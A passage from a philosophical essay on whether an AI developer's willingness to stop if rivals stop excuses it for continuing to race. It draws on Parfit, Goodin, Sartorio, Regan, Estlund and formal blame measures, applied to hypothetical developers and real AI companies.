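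Y is outside the group partly because of what Y would have done if X had behaved, and a pledge to stop if rivals stop is also a claim about what someone would do if others acted differently. Suppose A really would stop if B did, while B would never stop. Had B acted differently, A would have stopped too, and the risk would have been 2%. By Parfit's rule, the smallest group is then B alone. If A were eager and would have raced on without B, the group would include A. Parfit wasn't writing about developers, but this is probably the most help that a willing developer can get from him.

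The rule isn't much help once we take away the rescue. Suppose Y would never have touched the victim if X hadn't poisoned him, but shoots him for his wallet since he is dying anyway. The rule still leaves Y outside the group, but hardly anyone would say that Y did nothing wrong. The rescue makes Y's conduct acceptable in the original story, and a developer likewise needs some good that carrying on does and stopping wouldn't. If there is such a good, it would justify an eager developer equally well.

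The rule also gives a less clear answer when each developer is willing to stop if the other does. Either one could then have got the other to stop by stopping first, so there are two smallest groups, and Parfit concedes that his rule needs an addition when there is no single smallest group. Even without that addition, the no-difference argument is false if B would have followed A, because A's stopping would then have removed all eight points.

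Parfit considers a situation much like the assurance game, in which two people each do the best thing given what the other is doing and still end up with the second-best result. He says that each may still have failed to do what they ought to do. Each should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded the group to do so.

### Accomplice or principal

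The philosopher Christopher Kutz offers another reply to the no-difference argument in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that someone who intentionally participates in a collective wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference their own part makes. He discusses the Allied fire-bombing of Dresden in 1945, where hardly any individual airman affected how much of the city burned. In his view, an airman who meant to do his part in the raid still shares accountability for it.

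Kutz's view fits rival developers awkwardly, because A and B are trying to beat each other, and it would be odd to say that either intends to do its part in a joint project. It fits the people inside A much better. A's engineers, managers and investors mean to do their part in training its next model, and most of them are replaceable. An engineer may be willing to resign if B's engineers resign, but until they do, she still comes to work intending to help train the model.

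Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin grade accomplices in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Roughly, they ask how bad the main wrong is, how far the accomplice acted freely and knowingly, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Aid workers who feed a refugee camp may know that they are also feeding the armed men who control it. They don't share the gunmen's purpose, and this counts in their favour, but a knowing contribution can be enough for complicity without it. (Goodin has a separate argument about people whose partners refuse to cooperate.)

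Willingness to stop could lower developer A's score on shared purpose but not on the other factors, and it would help only with A's complicity in what B does. A is the principal for the system it trains itself, because it chooses to train the model, pays for it and decides when to release it, and no one else's purpose is involved. Describing A as "taking part in a race" can obscure this by making the race sound like someone else's project that A has reluctantly joined.

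A can also be an accomplice if its published results, trained staff or commercial success help B build faster. Its racing can then cause harm both through what A builds and through what B builds, and A's reluctance affects only one of these.

### Putting numbers on it

Two papers in computer science offer measures of blame precise enough to apply to A and B. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what an agent did with each of the alternatives it had. For each alternative they calculate

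blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − extra cost) ÷ *N*

Here δ is how much more likely the agent's act made the bad outcome than the alternative would have, or zero if it made the outcome no more likely. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, or zero if it would have cost no more. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger *N* makes cost count for less. The agent's overall score is the highest score that any alternative produces. The cost term accounts for cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by dying himself. We don't usually blame Bob, even though his choice determined whether Tom lived.

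Suppose stopping is free and B is certain to carry on. With the original figures, A's score for carrying on is one percentage point (10 minus 9). It is zero in the pure case, and also in the variant where A's stopping would raise the risk, because negative differences count as zero. An eager A and a willing A get the same score in each case.

The willing developer scores slightly worse once we count what each developer would lose by stopping. In the first example, *d* stood for the revenue and influence that A would lose by stopping, in percentage points of risk. A developer with a *d* of 4 would stop if its rival did, while one with a *d* of 10 would rather race. If *N* is 20, the willing developer scores 1 × (20 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.8 points, and the eager one scores 1 × (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 0.5. The willing developer is more to blame for not stopping alone because it would have lost less by doing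 so. If we instead use society's estimate of the losses for both developers, they score the same, so the willing developer doesn't get a lower score either way.

B's willingness matters far more to A's score. If there is a chance *p* that B would follow A's lead, the expected risk after A stops is 9 − 7*p*, and A's score before costs is 1 + 7*p*. If *p* is one in four, the score is 2.75 points, compared with 1 if *p* is zero. A can't simply assume that *p* is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the probabilities should sometimes be those the agent ought to have had, as with a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. A developer that has never tried to find out what its rival would do is in a similar position to the doctor.

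Willingness to stop might make a difference to intention, which they define separately. On their account, you intend an outcome, roughly, if you would have acted differently had you known your act couldn't affect it. A developer that races only to keep its rival from leading intends to affect who leads, and one eager to build may intend to make money, but neither intends a catastrophe.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner were uneasy about how their measure treats groups. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) illustrate the problem with the example of 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too. Each then gets a blame score close to zero, even though the fishermen as a group are plainly to blame.

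They solve this by scoring the group before its members. The group's score is how much it could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, with a deduction for how hard coordinating would have been. If the fishermen have no common language, the deduction is large and nobody is much to blame, but it is small if they could easily have agreed on fines. They then divide the total using the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for sharing out a joint gain or cost. It is the only rule that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total, they don't depend on how the agents are labelled, and an agent that contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another never gets a smaller share in the first.

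With two developers the rule is easy to apply. A's share is the average of what A could have removed alone and what its joining adds to what B could have removed alone. On the original figures, that is the average of 1 and 7 (8 minus 1), which is 4. Ignoring costs, the three versions come out like this, in percentage points of risk:

| Version | A could remove alone | B could remove alone | Both could remove | A's share | B's share |
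| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A lone stop changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A is more careful, and its lone stop raises the risk | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The blame score of a developer that would change nothing by stopping alone rises from zero to half of the total. Being the more careful developer lowers A's score by half a point. Being willing to stop if its rival stops doesn't lower it at all, because Friedenberg and Halpern ask whether the agents could have coordinated and at what cost, and deliberately leave aside whether they would have wanted to.

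Their worked example shows this. A committee of seven votes on a bill that everyone agrees should pass, though some members gain by voting no as long as it passes anyway. Five vote no, and it fails. The general wish to see the bill pass is rather like a conditional pledge, and it lowers nobody's score. Scores do depend on what a member believes and how much she would lose by switching her vote. One member who votes no thinks each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and would have lost a lot by switching. She scores about 0.073. A member with the same beliefs who would have lost less scores 0.120. A third would have lost as much as the first but thinks her colleagues had only a 40% chance of voting yes. She scores 0.125, because the bill had a greater need for lobbying. Even a member who votes yes scores 0.022.

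So pessimism about the others can increase a person's blame. This is a problem for a developer that defends itself by citing its rival's stubbornness. But if colleagues are almost impossible to persuade, lobbying them achieves little and the blame falls again.

A can fairly object to its four points if B would have refused whatever A offered, since A would then be answering for half of a joint stop that was never going to happen. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, A goes back to its individual score of one or zero if coordination was impossible, and gets a score in between if coordination was possible but expensive. For instance, if the cost of verifying a joint stop halves the group's score, A and B get two points each. But a developer that claims only that its rival doesn't want to stop hasn't earned the lower score, because something might still have got the rival to stop.

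Some people would reject the division altogether. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a comparison of collective blame to a stew, whose flavour can't be divided into fixed shares for each ingredient. They also mention the legal rule of joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers. They think this rule reflects more than blameworthiness, but if we applied it to blame, A would be answerable for all eight points. The exact figures matter less than whether we treat B's conduct as fixed, which gives A a low score, or ask what the two could have done together, which gives A a much higher one.

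### Whether the rival really would

The no-difference argument holds only if B would build a system as dangerous as A's about as soon. Parfit notes that killing a man who has already swallowed poison still shortens his life by a few minutes. If A's work brings a dangerous system forward by two years, everyone loses two years in which they would have been safer and researchers could have looked for a way to control it.

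A's racing can also be part of the reason B won't stop. When A shows that a method works, B can copy it without having to search for it. A's sales persuade investors that the field is profitable, and some of them invest in B. The excitement also attracts talented people to the field. Glover calls this kind of side effect a spiral. When people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too, so each decision that seemed to make no difference helps cause the collapse. An AI race can escalate in much the same way.

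This is a particular problem for a developer that says it would stop if its rivals did, since its racing makes that condition harder to meet. Suppose developer A says this about its rival B. If B would also stop if A did, A's racing is the only reason the condition is unmet. Even if B is less willing than that, A can't assume that B would act the same whatever A did.

However, closing A might speed B up, because some of A's engineers, chips and customers would probably go to B. The net effect would depend on how much B had relied on A for ideas and competitive pressure, which nobody has measured.

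People who worry about AI risk have argued over this question at length in an online forum, using Anthropic as their example. One participant, a machine-learning expert who had given up capabilities work about ten years earlier, couldn't tell what difference this had made. Had he continued, he might have concentrated on his bad ideas, or he might have sped OpenAI up by 2% just by sitting at its lunch table and asking good questions. He doubted that Anthropic stopping alone would lead to meaningfully better results or be the best use of the company's position.

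Another participant thought that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, it might add five to ten years, because everyone else was either following them or pursuing dead ends. He pointed to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. He wrote that plenty of people had been toying with the idea, but they invested heavily in it only after OpenAI's flashy demonstration. Someone else added that breakthroughs often come from a handful of people working in an unpopular direction. The estimate of five to ten years was a guess, and it seems less reliable when so many other developers are racing. The o1 example is more convincing because it concerns how one developer's success changes what the others do.

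A critic of Anthropic said that other people's plans to murder Bob don't make it acceptable for you to murder him, even if your attempt is slightly less likely to succeed. A defender of plans like Anthropic's answered that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The critic replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent, and that the public hasn't consented to anything. The defender compared Anthropic to a country that keeps its nuclear weapons while others have theirs. He thought keeping them could be right even though the weapons are terrible.

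He also conceded that he would consider it highly reckless for a company to push ahead if it alone could cause extinction and could remove the risk by stopping. His defence therefore rests mainly on the existence of rivals, and on the hope that a leading developer can win better regulation, set better norms and do safety research that others can't. A company could make this defence without being willing to stop.

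The two also disagreed about what rivals would do. The defender expected that if Anthropic stopped alone, it would have no significant effect on the other labs. The critic thought that closing a business worth billions for fear of extinction would frighten many people, including employees at those labs. No frontier developer has tried it, so both were guessing. OpenAI's response to a less drastic step offers a little evidence. It matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators in only nine hours. Letting evaluators in is much easier than stopping, and a promise doesn't guarantee compliance, but the response suggests that rivals sometimes react to what one developer does alone.

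## Whether a rival's refusal excuses someone who would have stopped

Suppose developer B won't stop, whatever A does. The no-difference argument may then help A, but it would help A just as much if A were eager to build. If A wants its willingness to stop to count in its favor, it needs an argument that depends on that willingness. The philosopher Robert Goodin offers one in a short article about people whose partners refuse to do their duty.

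### Goodin's argument

Goodin (2012), in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, considers a joint venture that several people all ought to undertake, in which each has a necessary part. Suppose, for instance, that a beam has fallen on someone and it takes two passers-by to lift it. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Being unwilling to do what you ought to do is no excuse for not doing it.
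2. The other passer-by's unwillingness can excuse you, because you can't lift the beam alone.
3. But it excuses you only if you were genuinely willing to do your part if the other did theirs.
4. So if neither of you was willing, neither of you has an excuse.

Without the third step, two people who both walked past the beam could each use the other's unwillingness as an excuse, and nobody would be to blame. The third step limits the excuse to at most one of them, because each person's excuse depends on the other being unwilling.

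This helps a developer that has made a conditional pledge. B's refusal can excuse the developer only if it can truthfully say "We would stop if they did", which an eager developer can't. Wishing for a joint stop isn't enough. On the first set of figures, a developer whose losses from stopping were worth 7.5 percentage points of risk could sincerely regret the race and still fail Goodin's test, because it would carry on after its rival had stopped.

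"Excuse" may be the wrong word. A willing passer-by who can't lift the beam alone seems to have done nothing wrong by not lifting it, so there may be nothing to excuse. *Being Fully Excused* raises a similar doubt about duress and compulsion, two other standard excuses, arguing that they can directly affect whether an act is permissible. Goodin's argument is useful to A whether B's refusal removes A's duty to stop or only excuses A for carrying on. But if it only excuses A, A may still owe the public something, whereas A would owe nobody an apology if the duty were gone.

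Some philosophers would give A less of an excuse. In *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, Woodard (2003) argues that you can have a reason to do something because it is your part in what a group ought to do. Most people who accept such reasons think they exist only if enough of the other members are willing to cooperate, but Woodard thinks you sometimes have a reason to play your part even if they aren't. On that view, A may have a reason to stop even after B has refused. A could accept this and still carry on if other considerations outweighed that reason, but it would have to say what they are.

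### Two surgeons and two buttons

Mutual refusal is a problem for moral theories that apply to each person separately. David Estlund illustrates this in *Utopophobia* (2020) with two surgeons, Slice and Patty, whose patient will die without an operation. Slice would have to cut and Patty would have to stitch, and cutting without stitching would only give the patient a worse death. Both go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice was right not to cut, since nobody was there to stitch, and Patty had no reason to come, since there was no wound. Each did the best thing given what the other was doing, but the patient died because both preferred golfing to operating.

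Estlund (2017), in *Prime Justice*, calls the general difficulty a "puzzle of plural obligation". It seems obvious that Slice and Patty ought to have operated, but this "ought" applies to two people, and neither could have fulfilled it alone. Goodin's third step at least stops them from using each other as an excuse, but it may not make Slice answerable for the death. If Slice had been willing and Patty had still gone golfing, the patient would have died anyway.

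Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, argues that people can be responsible in cases like this. Two workers at a chemical plant sit in separate rooms, each with a button. A dangerous chemical has leaked, and the plant will explode unless both press their buttons at the same moment, two seconds from now. They have no time to contact each other, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each independently decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

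In a second version, an automatic mechanism replaces the other worker, but its button jams. The remaining worker again keeps reading, and the plant explodes. In neither version could this worker have prevented the explosion by pressing their own button. But Sartorio thinks the worker is responsible for the explosion in the first version, and in the second only for not trying to prevent it, which makes the jam a matter of moral luck.

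Sartorio's reason is that if your failure relieved me of responsibility, mine would relieve you too. Neither of us would then be responsible for the explosion, even though it happened only because we both behaved badly. This problem doesn't arise when a jammed button relieves one person of responsibility, because a jam isn't wrongdoing.

She still has to explain how either worker can be responsible for an explosion that neither caused. She answers that their failure to press the two buttons together caused it. Each worker shares responsibility for that joint failure, and through it for the explosion. She adds in a note that a worker wouldn't be excused even if the colleague had been completely determined to do the wrong thing. She also notes that Parfit seems to have thought it makes no moral difference whether a person or a mechanism is in the other room.

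A developer that says "the rival will build it anyway" treats its rival rather like a jammed button. Sartorio's argument counts against this excuse if both developers are in the wrong, because then the rival's conduct is half of a joint failure, but not if the developer has done everything it should. If one worker had dropped the magazine and pressed the button, only the other would have been responsible for the explosion.

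The workers lose almost nothing by pressing their buttons, so a willing worker would press, and nobody would have to take that willingness on trust. Developer A would lose a great deal by stopping, and it hasn't stopped, though it says it would if B did. Whether Sartorio's argument clears A therefore depends on whether A was right to wait.

### What willingness changes

Goodin's third step faces a fairly serious objection. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Non-ideal accessibility*, says that if I can do something only if you do your part, and you won't, then it isn't true that I ought to do it. This condition concerns what I can do, whatever my attitude. An unwilling Slice was just as unable to complete the operation as a willing one would have been, so it is unclear why Patty's absence should excuse only a willing Slice.

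Slice's willingness to operate probably matters because it affects what explains the failure. If Slice was willing, the patient died because Patty went golfing. If Slice would have gone golfing anyway, Patty's absence doesn't explain why Slice wasn't in the operating theatre. In that case, Slice can truthfully say "I couldn't have saved the patient", but not "I would have saved the patient if I could".

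*Essentially Shared Obligations* (Björnsson 2014) gives an account of shared blame that supports this answer. Alice, Bertha and Claudia live around a lake and paint their boats with a solvent that, they have just learned, is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of them stop using it carelessly, but all three carry on out of laziness and the fish die. None of them could have saved the fish alone, so it is hard to blame any one of them for the deaths. But the fish died because the three of them didn't care enough, and Björnsson thinks this makes them jointly to blame. Roughly, his account is that we hold people responsible for an outcome when their motives are part of a normal explanation of it.

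If Alice cared as much as anyone could reasonably demand and Bertha and Claudia refused to stop, their lack of concern would explain the deaths, and Alice's motives would no longer be part of the explanation. This is close to Goodin's conclusion, but caring enough demands more than being willing to stop if someone else does. Alice might be willing to stop on that condition and still not care enough to tell her neighbours.

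Björnsson also describes a version in which each owner knows that the other two refuse to stop, and that stopping alone would make the fish die slightly sooner. He thinks none of them then has a duty to stop, and each may even have a duty not to, but the three still share a duty to save the fish. If they all cared as they should, each would have reason to think the others might help, and would then help too.

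He supports this with a principle he calls "Signal Willingness". Each member of a group has a duty to make their willingness known if knowing one another's willingness would make the group more likely to achieve something important. Other considerations can outweigh the duty, and a member can fulfil it with an explicit offer or "some modest first contribution". A conditional pledge could be such an offer. If it were sincere and specific enough, it would help get both developers to stop. By the same principle, a developer that would stop but has never told its rival is partly to blame for the rival's pessimism.

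### Readiness to cooperate as the duty itself

Some philosophers go further and treat readiness to cooperate as a duty in its own right. Thomas Hobbes gives an early version in *Leviathan* (1651). His second law of nature is practically a conditional pledge, requiring people to be willing, when others are too, to give up their right to all things and settle for as much liberty as they would allow others. In chapter 15, he explains that the laws of nature always bind us in conscience to want them to take effect, but don't always bind us to act on them. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". But Hobbes says that someone who has enough security that others will comply, and still doesn't comply, is seeking war.

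Hobbes's duty of conscience requires "an unfeigned and constant endeavour", which is more than a wish for peace. People can breach it even when their outward actions are correct, if their purpose is contrary to the law. So a reluctant A and an eager A could run identical training programmes while B carries on, and only the eager one would be in breach. But Hobbes bases the permission to hold back on self-preservation, which fits a state threatened by conquest better than a company threatened by falling revenue.

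Donald Regan worked out a more exact version in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers measure how good the result is for everyone:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each has done what ordinary act utilitarianism requires, because pushing alone would have lowered the total from 6 to 0. Yet if both had pushed, the total would have been 10.

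Regan's alternative, cooperative utilitarianism, requires each agent to be ready to cooperate, find out who else is ready, work out the best thing the cooperators can do together given how everyone else will behave, and do their part in it. If Whiff and Poof both follow this procedure, they both push. If Poof isn't a cooperator and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either. Whiff has then done everything morality requires and Poof hasn't, even though neither pushed.

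Regan proves that no theory that only tells people which acts to perform can guarantee that those who satisfy it, however many there are, will produce the best result open to them as a group. This is a strong argument for caring about dispositions. Whether Whiff did right depends partly on what Whiff was ready to do if Poof cooperated, and a conditional pledge describes that readiness.

Felix Pinkert makes a simpler proposal in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015). He keeps the requirement that agents produce the best consequences in the actual situation, and adds that they must be agents who would also act well in certain other possible situations. Slice does the right thing by staying away while Patty is golfing, but fails the added requirement because Slice would have stayed away even if Patty had come to work. Developer A meets the added requirement if it really would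 stop if B did.

How willing A is to stop depends largely on which possible situations count. A might stop if B stopped today, while A is ahead, but not if B stopped in a year, after overtaking A. It might also accept a stop only if its own staff did the inspecting. The more of these situations in which A would refuse to stop, the less its general willingness excuses it.

For Hobbes, Regan and Pinkert, morality requires everyone to be ready to cooperate. A developer that is ready to do so avoids one serious fault, but its readiness doesn't justify conduct that would otherwise be wrong.

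### Back to A and B

Applied to the two developers, Goodin's argument gives a different result for each combination of attitudes. In every case, both developers are still carrying on:

| | B would stop if A did | B would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A would stop if B did | There is no refusal to cite | A has an excuse and B doesn't |
| A would not | B has an excuse and A doesn't | Neither has an excuse |

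Goodin's argument is about whether A can blame B for the fact that they haven't stopped together, which A can do only if A is willing to stop and B isn't. The risk of catastrophe is 10% in all four cells, so the argument isn't about how dangerous A's work is.

Regan's theory does depend on the figures. If A and B are both ready to cooperate, they should both stop in every version of the example, because a joint stop reduces the risk to 2%. If B won't cooperate, a willing A has to do the best it can given that B is carrying on. Leaving aside what stopping would cost, this means:

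| Version | Risk if A carries on | Risk if A stops alone | What A should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 10% | 9% | Stop |
| A lone stop changes nothing | 10% | 10% | Either |
| A is more careful, and its lone stop raises the risk | 10% | 11% | Carry on |

So on the original figures, B's refusal doesn't give A permission to carry on. Regan counts everybody's good equally, so the revenue A would lose by stopping would have to outweigh one percentage point of catastrophic risk to the whole world.

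A's defence is strongest in the version where it is the more careful developer. If A is willing to stop if B does, it has done everything that cooperative utilitarianism requires. An A that was eager to build would also have been right to continue, given B's behaviour, and its only fault would be that it wasn't ready to stop if B did.

Even where A should carry on, this doesn't settle what the two developers ought to do. Estlund explains the difference with Professor Procrastinate, an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to accept a book review and write it. He could write it, but he won't if he accepts, so perhaps he ought to decline. Estlund calls the duty to decline "concessive" because it exists only on the assumption that the professor will do something wrong. His laziness doesn't remove his original duty to accept and write the review.

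"Given that B won't stop, A should carry on" is concessive in the same way. It may be true even though A and B both ought to stop. Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), argues that people who face a joint problem can have good reason to ask first what *we* should do, and only then work out their own parts. A developer that begins with "given that B won't stop" has skipped this question, and B probably has too.

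### Building something dangerous is not like failing to help

Goodin's argument is about failing to join others in doing what they all ought to do, such as lifting the beam. A developer that carries on is also building something that it believes may kill people. A can't bring the risk down to 2% by itself, but it can stop adding its own share of the danger at any time. Björnsson similarly observes that Alice might have a duty to stop polluting even if the other owners make it impossible for her to save the fish.

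Most duties not to endanger people work like this. If two drivers are racing through a village, neither can defend himself by saying that he would have slowed down if the other had. In a more extreme case from Parfit, X and Y both shoot a man, and either shot alone would have killed him. Suppose X was sincerely willing to hold fire if Y did. Taken literally, Goodin's argument might imply that Y's refusal excuses X for failing to join Y in sparing the man. But it would be ridiculous to conclude that X was free to shoot him.

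A's best reply is that the owners around the lake are also doing harm, since they use the solvent. Yet Björnsson thinks Alice may have a duty to continue if the others won't stop and her stopping alone would kill the fish sooner. A duty not to endanger people can hardly require a developer to stop alone if that would put them in more danger. This is a good reply for the careful developer whose departure would raise the risk to 11%. It doesn't help a developer who would change nothing by stopping alone, because that developer is in X's position.

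Another of Björnsson's cases shows the appeal of simply refusing to take part. Each boat owner expects the fish to die whatever she does, but decides she no longer wants to contribute to their deaths. All three stop independently, and the fish survive. If A and B both refused to build something that might kill everyone, the risk would fall to 2% without a treaty, an inspector or any trust between them. But if only the careful developer refused, the risk would rise.

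In the abstract of a talk published by Stockholm University, Goodin also argues that we have no general duty to help other people do their duty, but that we do have a duty to let them, which we owe mainly to the people their duty protects. If B ought to stop, A would therefore owe it to the public not to prevent B from stopping. Whether A's racing breaches this duty is debatable, since it gives B more to lose by stopping but doesn't make stopping impossible.

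### When stopping alone would do some good

Goodin's excuse also depends on your part achieving nothing unless the others do theirs. But on the original figures, A could remove one of the eight percentage points on its own. B's refusal can excuse A for not removing the other seven, but it doesn't prevent A from removing that one.

A may reply that morality doesn't demand unlimited sacrifices, and that reducing the risk by one percentage point isn't worth what it would have to give up. That could be right, although only an enormous loss could outweigh a one-point reduction in a risk to everybody's life. But then the size of the sacrifice is what excuses A. Its willingness to stop if B stops adds nothing to the excuse, except as a sign that A cares about the risk to some extent.

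The argument also assumes that B's refusal is a settled fact, when A usually has only an estimate. Lawford-Smith proposes a way to handle this. On her account, you can have a duty to bring something about only if

*P*(*S* | *A*) > *z*

Here *S* is the outcome, *A* is the action you could take that is most likely to produce it, and *z* is a threshold that depends on the stakes. She imagines having a 40% chance of finishing a marathon if she tries. If her colleagues will give $1,000 to charity if she finishes, the threshold might be 80%, so she has no duty to run. If a kidnapper will torture and kill her four closest friends unless she finishes, the threshold might be 20%, so she has a duty to run.

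Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that B would join a stop if A tried its best to bring one about. If a joint stop needed at least a 50% chance of success to count as within A's reach, A could have no duty to achieve it. It would be within reach under the 20% threshold that Lawford-Smith suggests when four lives are at stake, and the threshold should presumably be lower still for a catastrophe that could kill everyone. B's probable refusal therefore excuses A much less than B's certain refusal would.

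Lawford-Smith also allows that an outcome may be out of reach if you have tried often enough to bring it about and failed every time. She notes that someone who litters because they can't be bothered to find a bin presumably hasn't tried not to litter. A developer has decent evidence that a joint stop is out of reach if it has made its rivals several detailed offers and they refused each one, but not if it has only mentioned in interviews that it would like to stop.

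She is less lenient toward people who decide not to act. At the Copenhagen climate conference, she writes, China and the United States should have agreed to cut emissions with other states but decided not to. She concludes that her theory implies only that they ought to cooperate, though she would like it to cover what they should do if they don't. A developer whose rival has decided not to stop needs that guidance, and Regan's theory is more useful here.

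Regan's theory also explains why one refusal may not excuse everybody else. Suppose a third developer, C, would never stop. The risk is 10% if all three carry on or if only one stops, 8% if A and B stop without C, and 2% if all three stop. C's refusal rules out the 2%, but A and B can still lower the risk to 8% by stopping together. If both are willing, neither can use a rival's refusal as an excuse for carrying on. A developer that promises to stop only if *every* rival does has chosen a plan that any one rival can defeat by refusing.

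A and B could answer that C is the most reckless of the three and would take the lead if they stopped. The risk might then be higher than if nobody had stopped, in which case Regan would have A and B carry on. Amodei argues similarly that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones. Arguments like these depend on how fast and reckless C is, which A and B would have to establish. Even if Amodei is right, democracies could still slow down by up to the length of that lead.

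In a larger industry, no single developer's participation may be necessary, just as any two of the three boat owners could save the fish. Sartorio considers an election that a bad candidate wins by 30 votes to 20 while 50 people who favour the good candidate stay at home. Any eleven of them could have changed the result by voting. She suggests that each abstainer may be responsible for the fact that too few of them voted, and so for the result. An industry in which most developers wait for the others to stop would be in much the same position.

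### If everyone is willing

Goodin's excuse applies only when someone refuses to stop. If A and B would each stop if the other did, both meet his condition, but neither can cite a refusal by the other. The more developers share this willingness, the fewer it can excuse, and once they all share it, it excuses none. Each developer can then keep its excuse only by disbelieving a rival that has made the same pledge. None of the replies to Amodei's September essay was an offer to stop, so the industry hasn't reached this point, but every sincere pledge brings it closer.

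Developers who are willing to stop could instead cite mistrust as their excuse. A may believe that B is sincere today and still fear that B, or its next chief executive, would cheat. Hobbes would take this seriously, since he thinks we have to act on his laws of nature only when we have enough security that others will too. Mistrust may even be a better excuse than refusal, because it can excuse both developers at once. A and B could each have good grounds for suspicion without either having done anything wrong, whereas if both are unwilling to stop, both have failed to care enough.

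But mistrust excuses a developer only as long as the developer couldn't have done anything about it. Sartorio's workers had two seconds and no way to communicate, whereas the heads of AI companies have had years and can talk to each other. By Björnsson's standard, if people who cared enough would have made it known that they were ready to stop and found a way to check on each other, A and B share the blame for not having done so. Verification may turn out to be so difficult that even developers who cared a great deal would have failed. In that case the difficulty, rather than mistrust, would excuse A and B, but only if they had tried.

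The companies might instead cite a government's refusal. A joint stop may need a government to enforce it or to bring in foreign developers. If the government refuses, as President Trump did when the companies asked for a slower pace, every company could be willing to stop and still cite that refusal. Goodin's argument allows this, provided that the government's part is necessary. It probably is necessary for a worldwide stop. The case is weaker for a slowdown among a few American companies, and Altman has said that OpenAI can address safety without waiting for legislation. The companies would also have to be willing to let the government play its part, including by regulating them.

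This excuse leaves the government to answer for its refusal. If the government cites another government, Goodin's test applies to both, and if each would race regardless, neither one's refusal excuses the other. It also doesn't help them that everyone else feels the same way. Estlund imagines Bill asking whether his selfishness exempts him from the requirement to be less selfish. He says it doesn't, and he gives the same answer to Nina and Kim, who are in line behind Bill with the same question. The line might contain every human being, Estlund writes, but that "adds nothing to any individual's case".

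## Whether competitive pressure justifies or excuses carrying on

A developer that can't use its rival's refusal to stop as an excuse may still point to competitive pressure. It can say that stopping would leave the lead to someone worse, that competition forced it to carry on, or that it would be unfair to make it give up its business while its rivals profit.

### Leaving the lead to someone worse

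People who make the lesser-evil argument admit that carrying on is dangerous but think that stopping alone would be more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. This corresponds to the version of the A and B example in which A is the more careful developer and the risk rises from 10% to 11% if A stops alone.

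The argument has three premises:

1. A is safer than whoever would otherwise lead.
2. A can only make full use of its greater care from the front, for instance by doing safety research on the most advanced systems or by influencing regulation.
3. A's racing adds less risk than its presence removes.

Racing itself adds risk. Suppose the risk is 11% without A in the race. A's work adds three percentage points by hurrying everyone, while its research and good example remove four, so the risk with A in the race is 10%. But if A has overestimated its good influence and removes only two points, the risk with A is 12%. A should then stop, even though it is still the more careful developer. Nobody has measured either effect, so a developer could easily be wrong about whether it is helping.

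A's lead might also make B more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave like this, a careful leader pushes its rivals into cutting corners. But the result also suggests that A would be tempted to cut corners if it fell behind, which gives a careful developer a reason to stay ahead. Volunteers in a game have far less at stake than companies do, so this is weak evidence either way.

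In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, explains why he thinks a lone pause could backfire, giving his own views rather than the company's. He expects that a company that paused to raise the alarm in today's political climate would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see the pause as an opportunity. He adds that the leader of a race is the most credible person to propose a draw.

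He worries most about a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its system is safe but can't yet convince anyone that it is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it couldn't make a good enough case that one kind of risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

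Most of this explains why a lone pause might not persuade anybody, which supports only the version of the example where A's stopping changes nothing. To support the 11% figure, A also has to show that the race would be more dangerous without it. Karnofsky's point about fundraising and recruitment comes closest to showing this. He also thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but that nobody can yet describe them well enough to make a promise about them.

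### When every developer thinks it is the safest

B can make the same argument about A. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models what happens when competitors think like this. Two players race to deploy a powerful AI system, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. If a player believes it is safer than its rival, its gain from going first instead of second is

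π(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (π(self) − π(rival))

Here *V* is the prize, *I* is the cost of building the system, *D* is the harm from a catastrophe, and each π is the chance that a given player would deploy safely. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It disappears if the two players are equally safe, because the chance of catastrophe is then the same whoever goes first.

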